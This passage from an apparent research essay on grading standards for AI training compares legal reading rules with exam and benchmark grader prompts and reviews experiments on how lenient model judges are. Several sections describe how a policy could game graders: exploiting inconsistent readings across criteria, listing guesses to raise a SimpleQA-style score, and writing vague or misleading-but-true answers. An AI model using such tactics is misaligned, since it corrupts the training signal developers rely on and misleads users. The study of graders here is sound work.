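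Once the office has granted a patent, courts read its claims differently. In *Phillips v. AWH Corporation*, Judge William Bryson (2005) explained that courts give a claim the ordinary meaning it would have for a person of ordinary skill in the field who has read the whole patent. Edward Phillips had patented steel wall panels, useful for prisons, with internal "baffles". Lower judges had ruled that a baffle set at a right angle to the wall didn't count, partly because the patent described baffles angled to deflect bullets. The full appeal court reversed the ruling on infringement. By this stage the patent holder can't simply reword the claim, and competitors have had to rely on its existing wording to decide what they may build.

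Under two standards, the same sentence can mean one thing in the patent office and another in court, so an applicant may lose a claim that a court would have read more narrowly and upheld. The office accepts this drawback. Its examination guide, *Claims Must Particularly Point Out and Distinctly Claim the Invention*, describes the office as using "a lower threshold for ambiguity than a court's", quoting a judge who approved of the practice. In 2018, however, the office adopted the courts' standard for trials over patents it had already granted, to make the results more consistent.

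A policy under training seems more like a patent applicant than a patent holder, because it will soon answer similar questions and can add "shut the main valve" in a few words. But a patent examiner explains the objection in writing and the applicant revises the same claim, while a policy receives only a numerical score. Training can favour clearer wording only if the policy already uses it sometimes. If the policy names the main valve in 1% of its answers, 85% of groups of 16 answers will include none that name it, so a strict grader will have no clearer answer to reward in those groups.

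Patent law also shows why a grader should read an answer consistently. A patent holder benefits from a narrow reading of a claim when earlier work threatens it, and from a broad reading when suing a competitor. A policy can benefit in the same way if the grader reads its answer differently for two criteria in the same rubric. Suppose one criterion rewards shutting the main valve, and another deducts points for cutting off the whole building's water without warning the neighbours. A grader that reads charitably and scores each criterion separately could take "with the water off" in Answer B to mean the main valve for the reward and the valve under the sink for the penalty. Answer B would then get full marks on both criteria, although no single reading of its words would earn them.

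### Exact documents and nearly exact houses

Sellers who ship goods abroad often ask for a letter of credit, a promise by the buyer's bank to pay once the seller presents certain documents. Under article 14(a) of UCP 600, the standard international rules for these letters, the bank decides from the documents alone whether they appear on their face to comply.

The classic case is *Equitable Trust Company of New York v. Dawson Partners, Ltd* (1927), decided by the House of Lords. The buyers had asked for a quality certificate from "experts", but a code word in the cabled instructions could be read as singular or plural, and the bank paid against a certificate from one expert. The seller turned out to be a fraud. The buyers won, so the bank bore the loss. Viscount Sumner wrote that "There is no room for documents which are almost the same", because a bank that knows nothing of the underlying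 trade can't decide what will do well enough.

Even this rule leaves room for judgement. In a dispute over shipments of scrap metal, Mr Justice Hamblen (2009), in *Fortis Bank S.A /N.V & Anor v Indian Overseas Bank*, asked whether the documents complied when read "intelligently rather than mechanically". His rulings on individual documents resemble a grader's verdicts:

| What the letter of credit required | What the seller presented | Ruling |
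|---|---|---|
| Price term naming "Haldia/Kolkata" | Invoice naming only "Haldia" | Complies, since the ports were alternatives and the goods were shipped under Haldia papers |
| Buyer named as a party to notify | Buyer so named, but under the heading for packages and goods | Complies |
| Certificate that courier costs were "at our cost", meaning the seller's | Certificate with the words "at issuing bank's cost" | Does not comply |

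The sellers argued that the bank knew it would not have to pay the courier costs. Hamblen rejected this because whoever checks the documents should not have to investigate the facts. A grader that passes Answer C because any plumber would shut the valve is relying on the same kind of outside knowledge. But Hamblen was prepared to protect those who had acted on a reasonable reading of the bank's own instructions where these were ambiguous.

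Strict checking leads to refusals, which cause delay and extra fees. The ICC Banking Commission's *Technical Advisory Briefing No. 3* (2022) gives an estimate that banks refuse 65–80% of documents on first presentation. Most sellers still get paid in the end, because buyers usually waive the defects. The estimate is rough, and the ICC, the business organisation that publishes the rules, admitted in 2010 that the industry lacked comprehensive statistics.

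The figure also overstates the effect of strict reading, since many refusals were for documents that were late, missing or inconsistent with one another, and a lenient reader might have refused those too. Other refusals were invalid because the examiner didn't know the rules or the letter of credit was unclear. The ICC Banking Commission blames poor drafting and understanding more than the rules, and points out that the phrase "strict compliance" doesn't appear in UCP 600. It adds that some banks now treat the fees they charge for defective documents as an essential source of income, which gives them little reason to want fewer defects.

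Exporters have the requirements in front of them and lose money when they get them wrong, yet most first presentations reportedly fail. Refusing unclear documents is evidently not enough to produce clear ones. The ICC Banking Commission recommends explaining to exporters what caused each refusal and how to avoid it next time, information that a reward alone doesn't provide.

Building contracts show the opposite approach. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a New York builder had built a country house for about $77,000. The contract specified wrought-iron pipe made in Reading, but the owner later discovered that some came from other manufacturers. The builder had made an honest mistake, and the pipe was just as good. Replacing it would have meant tearing out large parts of the finished house. The owner withheld the last payment of about $3,500.

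Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a four-to-three majority, held that the builder had substantially performed the contract and could recover the money, less any difference in the value of the house, which was close to nothing. The decision didn't protect builders who deliberately depart from a contract, and owners could still make exact compliance a condition of payment if they said so plainly. The dissenting judges objected that the owner was entitled to the particular pipe he had asked for, whatever his reasons. Answer E raises the same dispute, because the criterion names the main valve but the one under the sink may do just as well.

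A training grader is closer to the bank than to the court. It usually sees only the text, just as a bank sees only a cargo's paperwork, whereas the owner and the court could inspect the pipe and compare its quality. A rejected answer also takes seconds to replace, and an exporter can often correct a certificate and present it again, but the builder stood to lose payment for work that nobody could cheaply redo.

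### True answers that mislead

Besides deciding whether a writer gets the benefit of a meaning that the words don't state, courts have to decide whether to hold a writer responsible for one.

Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified about his company's assets at a bankruptcy hearing. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and he replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

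Chief Justice Warren Burger explained how a listener could infer something false from the reply. Competent witnesses "do not usually answer in irrelevancies", so the lawyer may have taken the remark about the company as a denial of any personal account. This reasoning is very close to Grice's maxim of Relation. But the perjury statute covers only statements that the witness does not believe to be true. Burger also thought that prosecution was too drastic a remedy for a problem that one more question would have fixed. If juries could convict on implications, honest witnesses who misunderstood a question might be afraid to testify.

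*Perjury by Omission* criticises the decision for putting the burden on the questioner even when a witness leaves things out to mislead. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless kept to the same distinction in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). A man who had taken out three bank loans totalling $219,000 disputed his bill by saying that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The justices held unanimously that a law against "false" statements does not cover statements that are misleading but true. They added that context helps determine whether a statement is false. Even a literal reader therefore has to read an answer together with its question. Thompson himself conceded that the same words would have been false in reply to the question "did you borrow $269,000?"

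Burger contrasted perjury with fraud. Fraud law punishes people who create a false impression out of true statements, because they choose and arrange the statements themselves, whereas a lawyer controls what a witness gets to talk about. Like someone committing fraud, a policy usually decides what to include, and the grader scores the result without asking anything further. *Bronston* is therefore a poor argument for excusing misleading answers in training, because it relies mainly on the questioner's ability to press the witness.

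Suppose a person asks whether it is safe to change a tap with the water on, and Answer G is "Plenty of people have done it." That may be true, but most readers would take it as a yes. If the rubric penalises telling the reader that it is safe, a literal grader deducts nothing, while an ordinary-reader grader applies the penalty. A grader could also refuse Answer B credit for possibly implying the main valve, yet penalise Answer G for implying a false reassurance. That treats implied meaning unequally, but a reader can be harmed by missing a hint or by believing a false one. The policy could have prevented either harm by being explicit.

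### Rules that make the informed party speak

Contracts also leave things out entirely, and the law then supplies a term, called a default. A common approach is to supply the term most parties would have wanted. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), argued that courts should sometimes supply a term the better-informed party doesn't want, to give that party a reason to speak up and avoid the term. They called this a penalty default.

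Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft, which was to serve as the pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had not been told enough for both sides to expect that loss. A mill owner who wants to recover such losses must therefore tell the carrier that a delay would keep the mill idle.

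An invented example shows how the incentive works. Of 100 parcels, 90 would cost their owners £10 each if delayed, and the other 10 would cost £200 each. A parcel has a 10% chance of delay, which the carrier can cut to 2% by spending £5 on extra care. The carrier can't tell the parcels apart and charges each owner what it expects to spend on care and compensation. For the owner of a £200 parcel, the total expected cost, including any loss that the carrier doesn't cover, is:

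| Rule | Owner stays silent | Owner tells the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier owes the whole loss | £2.90 | £9 |
| Carrier owes only £10 unless told of a higher loss | £20 | £9 |

If the carrier owes the whole loss, owners of valuable parcels don't mention the value, and other customers subsidise them. The carrier then doesn't know which parcels need extra care. Under the limited rule, these owners have a reason to disclose the value, and the carrier takes extra care where it is worth the money.

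Some gaps in a contract don't call for a penalty. Under the US code for sales of goods, a court can fill in a missing price with a reasonable one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. Ayres and Gertner explained that the parties can easily state a quantity, while a court would struggle to guess it. For the tap criterion, the policy can likewise name a valve more easily than a grader can work out which one its answer refers to.

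Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains no true penalty defaults and that the usual examples have other explanations. Ayres disputed this. Jason Johnston had pointed out in 1990 that an informed party may stay silent for strategic reasons even when the default rule penalizes silence. A carrier without competitors could raise its price after learning how much a delivery matters, so a mill owner might prefer to say nothing and take the risk.

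Johnston's objection carries little weight here because a policy doesn't bargain with its grader. A more serious problem is that the rule assumes the silent party has the information. If a policy lacks the information about which valve to close, and a vague answer and a wrong one both score zero, its best option is to guess. A penalty for silence then produces confident guesses, and some readers would have been better off with "I'm not sure which valve".

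### How much context a reader may use

None of these rules specifies what evidence a reader may consult before deciding that words are unclear. Textualists want courts to rely mainly on the written contract, while contextualists would also admit earlier negotiations, past dealings and the customs of the trade.

Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott made the best-known economic case for textualism in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003). Their argument covers only contracts between business firms. Courts will sometimes misread a contract whatever evidence they hear, but if the mistakes favour each side equally often, they roughly cancel out for a firm that makes many contracts. Hearing more evidence would make the mistakes smaller but trials longer and more expensive, so most firms would rather write their contracts more carefully and have courts consider only limited evidence.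 Firms that want a court to consider context can say so in the contract.

Contextualists reply that words have no meaning apart from how people use them. In a 1968 California case, a contractor had promised to cover a power company's losses from "injury to property", and then damaged the company's own turbine. The contractor said that both sides had meant only other people's property. The trial judge refused to hear evidence on the point because he thought the words were plain. Chief Justice Roger Traynor reversed the ruling, reasoning that a judge who finds words plain is relying on his own linguistic background, which the parties may not share. Twenty years later, Judge Alex Kozinski complained that Traynor's approach left every contract open to dispute over its meaning, however clearly the parties had written it.

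Firms' choices of governing law give Schwartz and Scott some support. Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller found in 2009 that nearly half of the contracts they sampled from US public companies adopted New York law, which is comparatively textualist, and far fewer adopted California's. But firms may also choose New York for its experienced commercial courts.

The argument that mistakes cancel out doesn't carry over to training. A firm can't easily change its contracts to attract favourable misreadings, but training moves a policy towards whatever wording the grader misreads in its favour, so the mistakes no longer balance. However, the grader can easily consult the question, which is relevant context. The policy's private reasoning, where a developer records it, is more like the earlier negotiations that textualists exclude. It may show that the policy had the main valve in mind, but the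 person at the sink never sees that reasoning.

### What decides between the rules

Most of the differences between these rules come from who wrote the words, who can still revise them, who gains if they stay vague, and which mistake does more harm.

| Situation | Who wrote the words | Who can revise them | Who gains from vagueness | The costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-form contract | The stronger party | The same party, for future customers | Usually the drafter | Letting the drafter profit from its own unclear terms |
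| Patent application | The applicant | The applicant, at once | The applicant | Granting a claim that covers too much |
| Granted patent | The patent holder | Nobody, easily | Either side in a lawsuit | A meaning that skilled readers could not have foreseen |
| Letter of credit | The buyer's bank writes the terms, the seller most documents | The seller, until the deadline | Whoever has something to hide | Paying for worthless goods |
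| Finished house | Usually both parties | Nobody, cheaply | Neither, if the mistake was honest | Losing payment for sound work |
| Sworn testimony | The witness | The witness, if the lawyer asks again | An evasive witness | Convicting someone who told the truth |
| Silent shipping contract | Nobody | The better-informed party, beforehand | The better-informed party | Leaving the carrier uninformed |

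Legal rules are most lenient when the words are hard to revise and a wrong refusal would ruin someone, as with the house. They are strictest when the writer can easily fix the words and gains by leaving them vague. An answer in training mostly fits the second case, because the policy can word its next answer differently and a lenient grader would reward vagueness. It is harder to settle by analogy whether wrongly rejecting an answer does more harm than wrongly accepting one, because that depends on how each mistake affects the policy.

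The comparison with law also fails because the legal rules protect the person being judged. Cardozo protected a builder from losing payment for honest work, and Burger protected witnesses from prosecution. A policy has no comparable rights and has not spent money or changed its plans in reliance on a favourable reading, so an adverse verdict does it no injustice. Wrongly failing a good answer still harms developers and later users, because it discards useful training signal and may teach the policy to write for the rubric instead of the reader.

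The same difference weakens the case for reading an unclear criterion in the policy's favour. Courts read unclear terms against an insurer partly to protect customers who had no say in the wording. A developer's rubric has no such customer, and the developer can rewrite an unclear criterion and grade the answers again. Passing Answer E in the meantime makes sense only if closing the valve under the sink is good advice.

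Legal rules also influence writers before any dispute arises, since an insurer's lawyers can look up how courts will read a clause. A model in training, however, normally learns a grader's reading standard only from the rewards it receives. If the instructions tell the grader to read unclear answers against the writer but the grader passes vague answers anyway, the model adapts to the verdicts.

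## Reading rules in examinations and in published grader prompts

Examination boards, quiz organisers and AI developers also have to decide how to treat unclear answers, and many publish their rules. These documents show what experienced markers and developers considered sensible, but not whether anyone follows the rules. Developers wrote most rules for model graders in order to measure finished models, so the wording may fail once a policy trains against it.

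### Benefit of the doubt in examinations

Teachers who mark for Cambridge International, a British examination board, write "bod" (benefit of doubt) beside an answer that is "not wholly satisfactory" but contains enough to earn the mark. The board leaves "enough" to the teacher's judgement. The annotation lets a second marker find and check every generous decision. A model grader that returns only true or false gives doubtful and clear passes the same label.

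The board is stricter about method marks in physics. A learner earns one only if the marker can see the required point in the answer, and a learner who misses a method mark also loses every mark that depends on it.

Pearson Edexcel's *Functional Skills Mathematics Mark Scheme* (2023) requires examiners to reward what learners have shown they can do rather than penalise omissions. Under this rule, Answer C ("Unscrew the tap carefully so you don't flood the kitchen") would lose no marks for leaving out the valve, but it still wouldn't earn the mark for mentioning it.

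Examiners who are unsure how Pearson Edexcel's scheme applies refer the answer to a senior examiner. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of language models' factual accuracy, similarly lets its model grader choose "unknown" when it can't determine whether an answer matches the reference. The developers found that this option made the grader more accurate.

Boards also have rules for learners who give too many answers. When a paper asks for three ticks and a learner makes more, the Welsh board WJEC takes off a mark for each extra tick, according to its *Understanding assessment instructions*. If three of six statements are correct, a learner who ticks all six scores 3 − 3 = 0. Answering an extra question takes more effort than adding a tick, and the board treats it more leniently. If a learner answers two questions where the paper required only one, the board marks both and counts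 the better one.

Specific mark schemes leave less doubt about how to mark an answer. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, a Cambridge Assessment paper, reports that examiners in England generally agree more closely on structured questions marked point by point than on essays. Rubrics give model graders similarly specific criteria.

Giving the benefit of the doubt makes more sense when grading an examination, which tests what the learner understands, than when grading advice, which its reader has to understand.

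### Asking for more in quizzes

In American quiz bowl, teams of students answer questions aloud, and the moderator can ask for more when an answer is incomplete. Players call this a "prompt", which is unrelated to the prompts that instruct language models. PACE's *Official Gameplay Rules 2026*, written for a US school championship, requires the moderator to prompt when an answer is "not outright incorrect" but isn't specific enough. The player then has three seconds to add detail, and the moderator keeps prompting as long as each reply gets closer to the correct answer.

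Asking helps because players who know different amounts can give the same incomplete answer. The *Gameplay Rules* (2025) of NAQT, a company that writes quiz questions, give the example of a player who says only "Roosevelt" when the answer is Eleanor Roosevelt. Accepting this would reward a player who was thinking of Franklin, and refusing it would punish one who meant Eleanor. The moderator avoids both errors by saying something like "more information, please".

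Moderators have to avoid giving away the answer. NAQT normally forbids them to mention what kind of information is missing, so they can't say "I need a first name". If the answer is London, the moderator may ask for more after "England", but "Northern Hemisphere" can be too general for a follow-up. PACE doesn't let moderators ask for more when a player lists too few items, such as one country when two are required. NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines* (2025) generally reserve follow-up questions for responses the question writer has marked in advance.

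Players can't get around these rules by listing possibilities, because only the first answer counts. PACE treats "It's not Chaucer" as the answer "Chaucer". Extra details can also make an answer wrong. "Aesop's *The Odyssey*" is wrong whether the expected answer was Homer or the poem, because Aesop didn't write it.

Some researchers have tested graders that ask questions. Such a grader could ask for more detail after Answer B ("With the water off, unscrew the tap"). Asking "Which valve?" would reveal that the valve matters, while "Please be more specific" would not. But the clarification helps the person at the sink only if they see it.

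### What a short factual answer may leave out

SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, and several later benchmarks have adapted its grader prompt. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had a model compare each answer with a reference answer and grade it as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The SimpleQA grader prompt tells the grader not to punish answers for leaving out "information that would be clearly inferred from the question". If the question asks for a height in metres, "1.75" needs no unit, and "Michelle" is enough for the name of Barack Obama's wife. Under a similar NAQT rule, a player can answer "Korean" instead of "Korean War" once the moderator has read out "name this 1950–1953 war". Any reader could fill these gaps from the question, so the grader doesn't need the reference answer to do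 so. This is close to how an ordinary reader would read the answer.

The question doesn't always supply what an answer leaves out. Suppose it asks for the names of Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. Wei and colleagues grade "Malia" alone as incorrect, but they grade it as not attempted if the answer also admits to not knowing the other name. Grice's maxim of Quantity can explain the difference. "Malia" alone suggests that there is only one child, which is false, and the admission cancels that suggestion. The grader therefore has to count an implied falsehood against the answer, even though "Malia" doesn't literally contradict the reference.

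Hedging makes little difference to the grade. An answer that gives both names but says it needs checking is still correct, and a wrong name is incorrect whether it is given tentatively or confidently.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. In another check, the grader rejected 56 of 1,000 answers written by a human trainer, 15 of them by mistake. These are good results, but the benchmark's developers chose questions with a single indisputable answer, so the grader had much less to interpret than it would when grading advice.

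Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), who cleaned up 1,000 of the questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for answers that the original grader graded inconsistently. They had it grade each answer ten times, with its output set to vary more than usual, and read the answers whose grades disagreed most. These were typically approximate numbers, evasive replies, and correct answers with extra information.

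Their revised prompt makes the grader ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference. For numbers, the developers wrote the permitted error into each question's reference answer, so the grader no longer has to decide how much imprecision to allow. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The new version accepts anything between 8,199 and 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 now passes. Small counts still have to be exact.

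Haas and colleagues also changed the rule for answers that list several guesses. The original prompt treats such a list as incorrect. Under the revised one, the answer has to settle on one candidate, which the grader then marks, and an answer that never settles counts as not attempted. Haas and colleagues wanted to ensure that listing guesses brings no benefit. However, the benchmark's main score penalises an incorrect answer more than one not attempted:

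score = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + 2 × incorrect + not attempted)

A model with 40 correct and 60 incorrect answers scores 0.40. If it turns 20 of the incorrect answers into lists of guesses, its score rises to 0.44, although its knowledge has not increased.

Graders can also overuse the "not attempted" grade. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark of the same kind, reports that its grader often gave this grade to incorrect answers. After counter-examples were added to the prompt, the grader's agreement with human experts on this distinction rose from 75.27% to 97.58% on one model's answers.

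Prompts for this kind of task still differ considerably. *Cortex* (2026) uses a prompt that counts an incomplete answer as incorrect, while the grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference. Answer B could pass under the second prompt, because "with the water off" arguably covers shutting the main valve, which is one way to turn the water off. It could not pass under the *Cortex* prompt.

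### Rubrics and the "such as" exception

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, tests models on medical conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 different criteria. Many criteria have several parts, and the grader has to consider every part.

The grader prompt reprinted in *MEDIC* (2024) makes an exception for examples. If a criterion introduces a list with "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer doesn't have to cover the whole list. One criterion requires a statement that iron supplements can upset the stomach and gives nausea, vomiting and constipation as examples. An answer that mentions only cramps, which are not on the list, still passes.

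Mahmoud and colleagues give their training graders nearly the same instructions and state that the verdict must be false if any part of a criterion is missing. In their narrower illustration of the exception, an answer that mentions only LED bulbs meets a criterion about saving electricity that lists LED bulbs as an example. A grader that learns the rule from this illustration has less reason to accept an unlisted example.

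The exception works well when a list only illustrates a category. It can fail with "including", because people also use that word to introduce requirements. Suppose the tap rubric contained the criterion "Gives safety precautions, including shutting the main valve first". Whoever wrote it probably wants the answer to mention shutting the valve, but the exception makes that optional, so an answer that only recommends safety goggles could pass. Giving the valve its own criterion would avoid this.

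Mahmoud and colleagues' published prompt has no rule for points that an answer only implies, so the grader has to use its own judgement on Answer B. The prompt does have an explicit rule about multi-part criteria, but in their training runs the graders still credited many answers that met only part of a criterion.

### Omitted steps in proofs

Every proof written for people leaves out some steps, so a marker who insisted on all of them would fail everyone. Olympiad markers can instead decide beforehand which steps must appear. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Proof or Bluff?* to mark language models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad.

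Each problem was worth seven points. For the first problem, the markers split the points 1, 3, 2 and 1 across four stages of the proof. They withheld the last point if the solver had not proved a small fact about how many digits a certain number has, which a less careful writer might take for granted, so a proof missing only that step scored six.

Petrov and colleagues told the models roughly what the markers expected: to include all steps, because skipping important ones would lower the grade. The models still often treated crucial steps as trivial and didn't justify them.

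Partial credit gives a training grader an alternative to simply passing or failing an answer with a gap. Suppose that four of 16 proofs are complete, four lack only the fact about digits, and eight are worthless. The table shows the advantages under the GRPO formula:

| Proof | Pass or fail | Seven points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | +1.73 | +1.15 |
| One small gap | −0.58 | +0.84 |
| Worthless | −0.58 | −0.99 |

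With pass-or-fail marking, training discourages a nearly complete proof as much as a worthless one. With marking out of seven, it encourages the nearly complete proof, but less than a complete one. Later in training, when half of the policy's proofs are complete and none are worthless, the same marks give +1 to a complete proof and −1 to a nearly complete one. A grader that marks out of seven can therefore tolerate omissions early in training and discourage them later without changing its standard.

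But a detailed scheme doesn't guarantee careful marking, even when it comes with strict instructions. Petrov and colleagues also gave their scheme to three model graders, along with a correct solution and an instruction to check that the proof included every step. Two of the three consistently awarded far too many points. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human experts gave them 0.9. These models are now long out of date.

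With formal languages such as Lean, a program checks whether the whole proof is valid, which removes the doubt about omitted steps. Petrov and colleagues considered this check too harsh on mostly correct reasoning, since a minor error can make an otherwise valid proof fail.

### The rules side by side

A dash in this table means that none of the rules described above covers the case.

| Scheme | Omission | Ambiguity | Hedging | Several answers | Contradiction |
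|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination boards | No penalty, but no mark for the missing point | Benefit of the doubt if the answer contains enough | – | One mark off for each extra tick | – |
| Quiz bowl | Fine if the question supplies the words | Moderator asks for more | Hesitation doesn't matter | Only the first counts | A false detail can make the answer wrong |
| SimpleQA | Fine if the question implies the point | Not attempted, if nothing contradicts the reference | Doesn't matter | Incorrect | Incorrect |
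| SimpleQA Verified | As in SimpleQA | As in SimpleQA | Fine if the answer commits to one candidate | Not attempted, unless the answer settles on one | Incorrect |
| HealthBench and Mahmoud and colleagues | Every part counts, except examples after "such as" | – | – | – | – |
| Olympiad marking | Loses the points for that step | – | – | – | – |

If the expected answer is "Shut the main water valve before removing the tap", the quiz rules and SimpleQA treat the three tap answers differently. Answer A ("Shut the main valve, then unscrew the tap") passes under both. Answer B is a less specific version of the expected answer, so a PACE moderator would ask for more. A SimpleQA grader can't ask, and would grade Answer B "not attempted" because the question doesn't imply which valve to close and the answer contradicts nothing.

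Answer C gives different advice rather than a vaguer version of the same advice, so the moderator would rule it incorrect. A SimpleQA grader would probably choose "not attempted" again. But it could also grade Answer C as incorrect, like the bare "Malia", because instructions that don't mention a valve suggest that no valve needs closing.

If only correct answers receive a reward, Answers B and C both get nothing. Wei and colleagues also describe a score that gives one point for a correct answer, zero for one not attempted, and a penalty for an incorrect one. With a penalty of nine points, naming a valve scores above zero on average only if the policy is right more than nine times in ten. Below that rate, the policy does better with Answer B, which scores zero, the same as "I'm not sure which valve".

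## Experiments on how lenient model judges are and how prompts change it

A written rule helps only if the grader follows it, and a grader with no rule for unclear answers still has to pass or fail them. Researchers have measured whether model judges tend to pass or fail such answers and how much different instructions change that tendency.

In an early test, *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine language models answer 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short reference answers. They then compared the verdicts of 13 judges (11 language models and two simple string-matching programs) with those of human markers. The human markers agreed with one another almost perfectly, so most disagreements between a person and a judge were the judge's mistakes.

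The two best model judges caught nearly all answers that named the wrong person or thing, but missed most of those that Thakur and colleagues classed as under-specified. On answers from a small, weak model, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the first kind and 34% of the second, while Llama-3 70B caught 97% and 23%. In their example of an under-specified answer, the question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the answer lists the right people but writes "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers.

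Whether passing that answer is a mistake depends on the reading standard. The Tudors had only one Edward, one Mary and one Elizabeth, so a reader can tell from the question who is meant, and an ordinary reader would probably accept the answer. Some of what the study counts as leniency may therefore be sensible reading that its marking rules didn't allow. An answer like B ("With the water off, unscrew the tap") is different because the reader can't tell from the question which valve to close.

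Other errors can't be excused this way. When every answer was just "Yes" or "Sure", some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, still marked many of them correct. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a judge given an irrelevant answer may instead grade the reference answer, which is in its prompt and is always correct.

### Competing measures of leniency

The judges in this study are long out of date, but its estimate of leniency is still useful. Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability Pc and otherwise says "correct" with probability P+, whether or not the answer is correct. A P+ above 0.5 means that, in those other cases, the judge accepts more often than it rejects. They report P+ for eight judges. Seven were above 0.5, from 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.99 for Llama-2 70B, and JudgeLM-7B was at 0.19.

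The two numbers together give a judge's error rates:

false acceptance rate = (1 − Pc) × P+

false rejection rate = (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

GPT-4 Turbo had a Pc of 0.87, so by this estimate it accepted about 9% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of correct ones.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. That share depends on the answers as well as on the judge. Take the lenient grader from the earlier example, which accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones, and let it grade 1,000 answers from policies of different ability:

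| Correct answers | False acceptances | False rejections | Share of errors that are acceptances | P+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 2 | 99% | 0.91 |
| 500 | 100 | 10 | 91% | 0.91 |
| 900 | 20 | 18 | 53% | 0.91 |

P+ is the share the judge would have if half the answers were correct. During training, the share could fall from 99% to 53% just because the policy improved, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the grader had become stricter.

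The difference between the measures may also explain an apparent contradiction in the results of Thakur and colleagues. The judges that agreed best with people tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances, although their P+ was above 0.5. With GPT-4 Turbo's error rates, false rejections outnumber false acceptances when more than 69% of the answers are correct.

When a judge awards marks instead of a pass or fail, researchers often report its bias, which is how many marks above or below human graders it scores on average. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a bias near zero, so researchers usually also report the average size of the error.

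### What a more detailed prompt changes

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested much newer judges. They took 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them. Each judge received the question, the answer and the reference answer, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". They combined ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs.

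The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst design still managed 92.7%. Prompt detail hardly affected accuracy, which was 96.6% with a bare instruction and 96.0% with a long prompt containing principles, steps and 14 worked examples. But the share of errors that were false acceptances fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. Multiplying these shares by the published error totals gives the approximate number of each kind of error:

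| Judge | Prompt | False acceptances | False rejections | Share that are acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | Bare | 330 | 76 | 81% |
| | Detailed | 249 | 226 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | Bare | 31 | 7 | 82% |
| | Detailed | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| gpt-oss 120b | Bare | 16 | 9 | 64% |
| | Detailed | 4 | 25 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Bare | 19 | 4 | 83% |
| | Detailed | 22 | 54 | 29% |

Across all models, the detailed prompt removed a quarter of the false acceptances and tripled the false rejections. Most of the fall in measured leniency came from the added false rejections. If false rejections had stayed at 76, the share of errors that were false acceptances would have dropped only to 77%.

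DeepSeek V4 Pro shows most clearly why that share shouldn't be relied on alone. It looks far stricter with the detailed prompt, yet it accepted slightly more wrong answers than before and rejected 50 more correct ones. Both changes would make it a worse grader for training. GPT-5.5 made 13 fewer false acceptances but 11 more false rejections, which many developers would consider a fair trade.

The detailed prompt may have caused rejections by changing what counts as correct. It instructs the judge to accept equivalent forms of an answer, but also to check the reasoning and to fail the whole response for one critical error. A response that reaches the right result by a faulty argument could pass with the bare prompt and fail with the detailed one.

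This is hard to settle because of how Vaugrante and Hagendorff decided which answers were correct. If at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed about an answer, the majority verdict became the true label, and people resolved only the remaining 47 cases. If six or fewer designs found a real flaw that the others missed, the study counted their verdicts as false rejections. Most of the rejections that the detailed prompt added were on items labelled by such a majority.

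Deriving labels partly from the judges also hides mistakes that all the judges share. All 60 designs agreed on 429 of the 600 items, so those items count as error-free by definition. If every judge had accepted the same kind of vague answer, the study would have recorded perfect accuracy on those answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that this way of labeling weakens their findings on accuracy.

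People resolved the 47 ambiguous items, and the judges were right on these only 64% of the time. These items make up 8% of the set but account for 79% of the errors, most of them false acceptances. Pairs of designs that differed only in the model disagreed on an average of 36.5% of the ambiguous items, so the choice of grader model affects the verdict on many of them.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient model, and 97% of its errors were false acceptances. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest it may have favoured the answers because they came from another Google model. Giving the judges more or less time to reason had no significant effect on accuracy or leniency.

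Longer instructions also had mixed results in the earlier study by Thakur and colleagues. When they expanded their prompt from 45 to 301 tokens (words or pieces of words), the three best judges agreed slightly more with people, while the others agreed less. The weaker judges may have been unable to follow so many instructions at once.

### Grading without a reference answer

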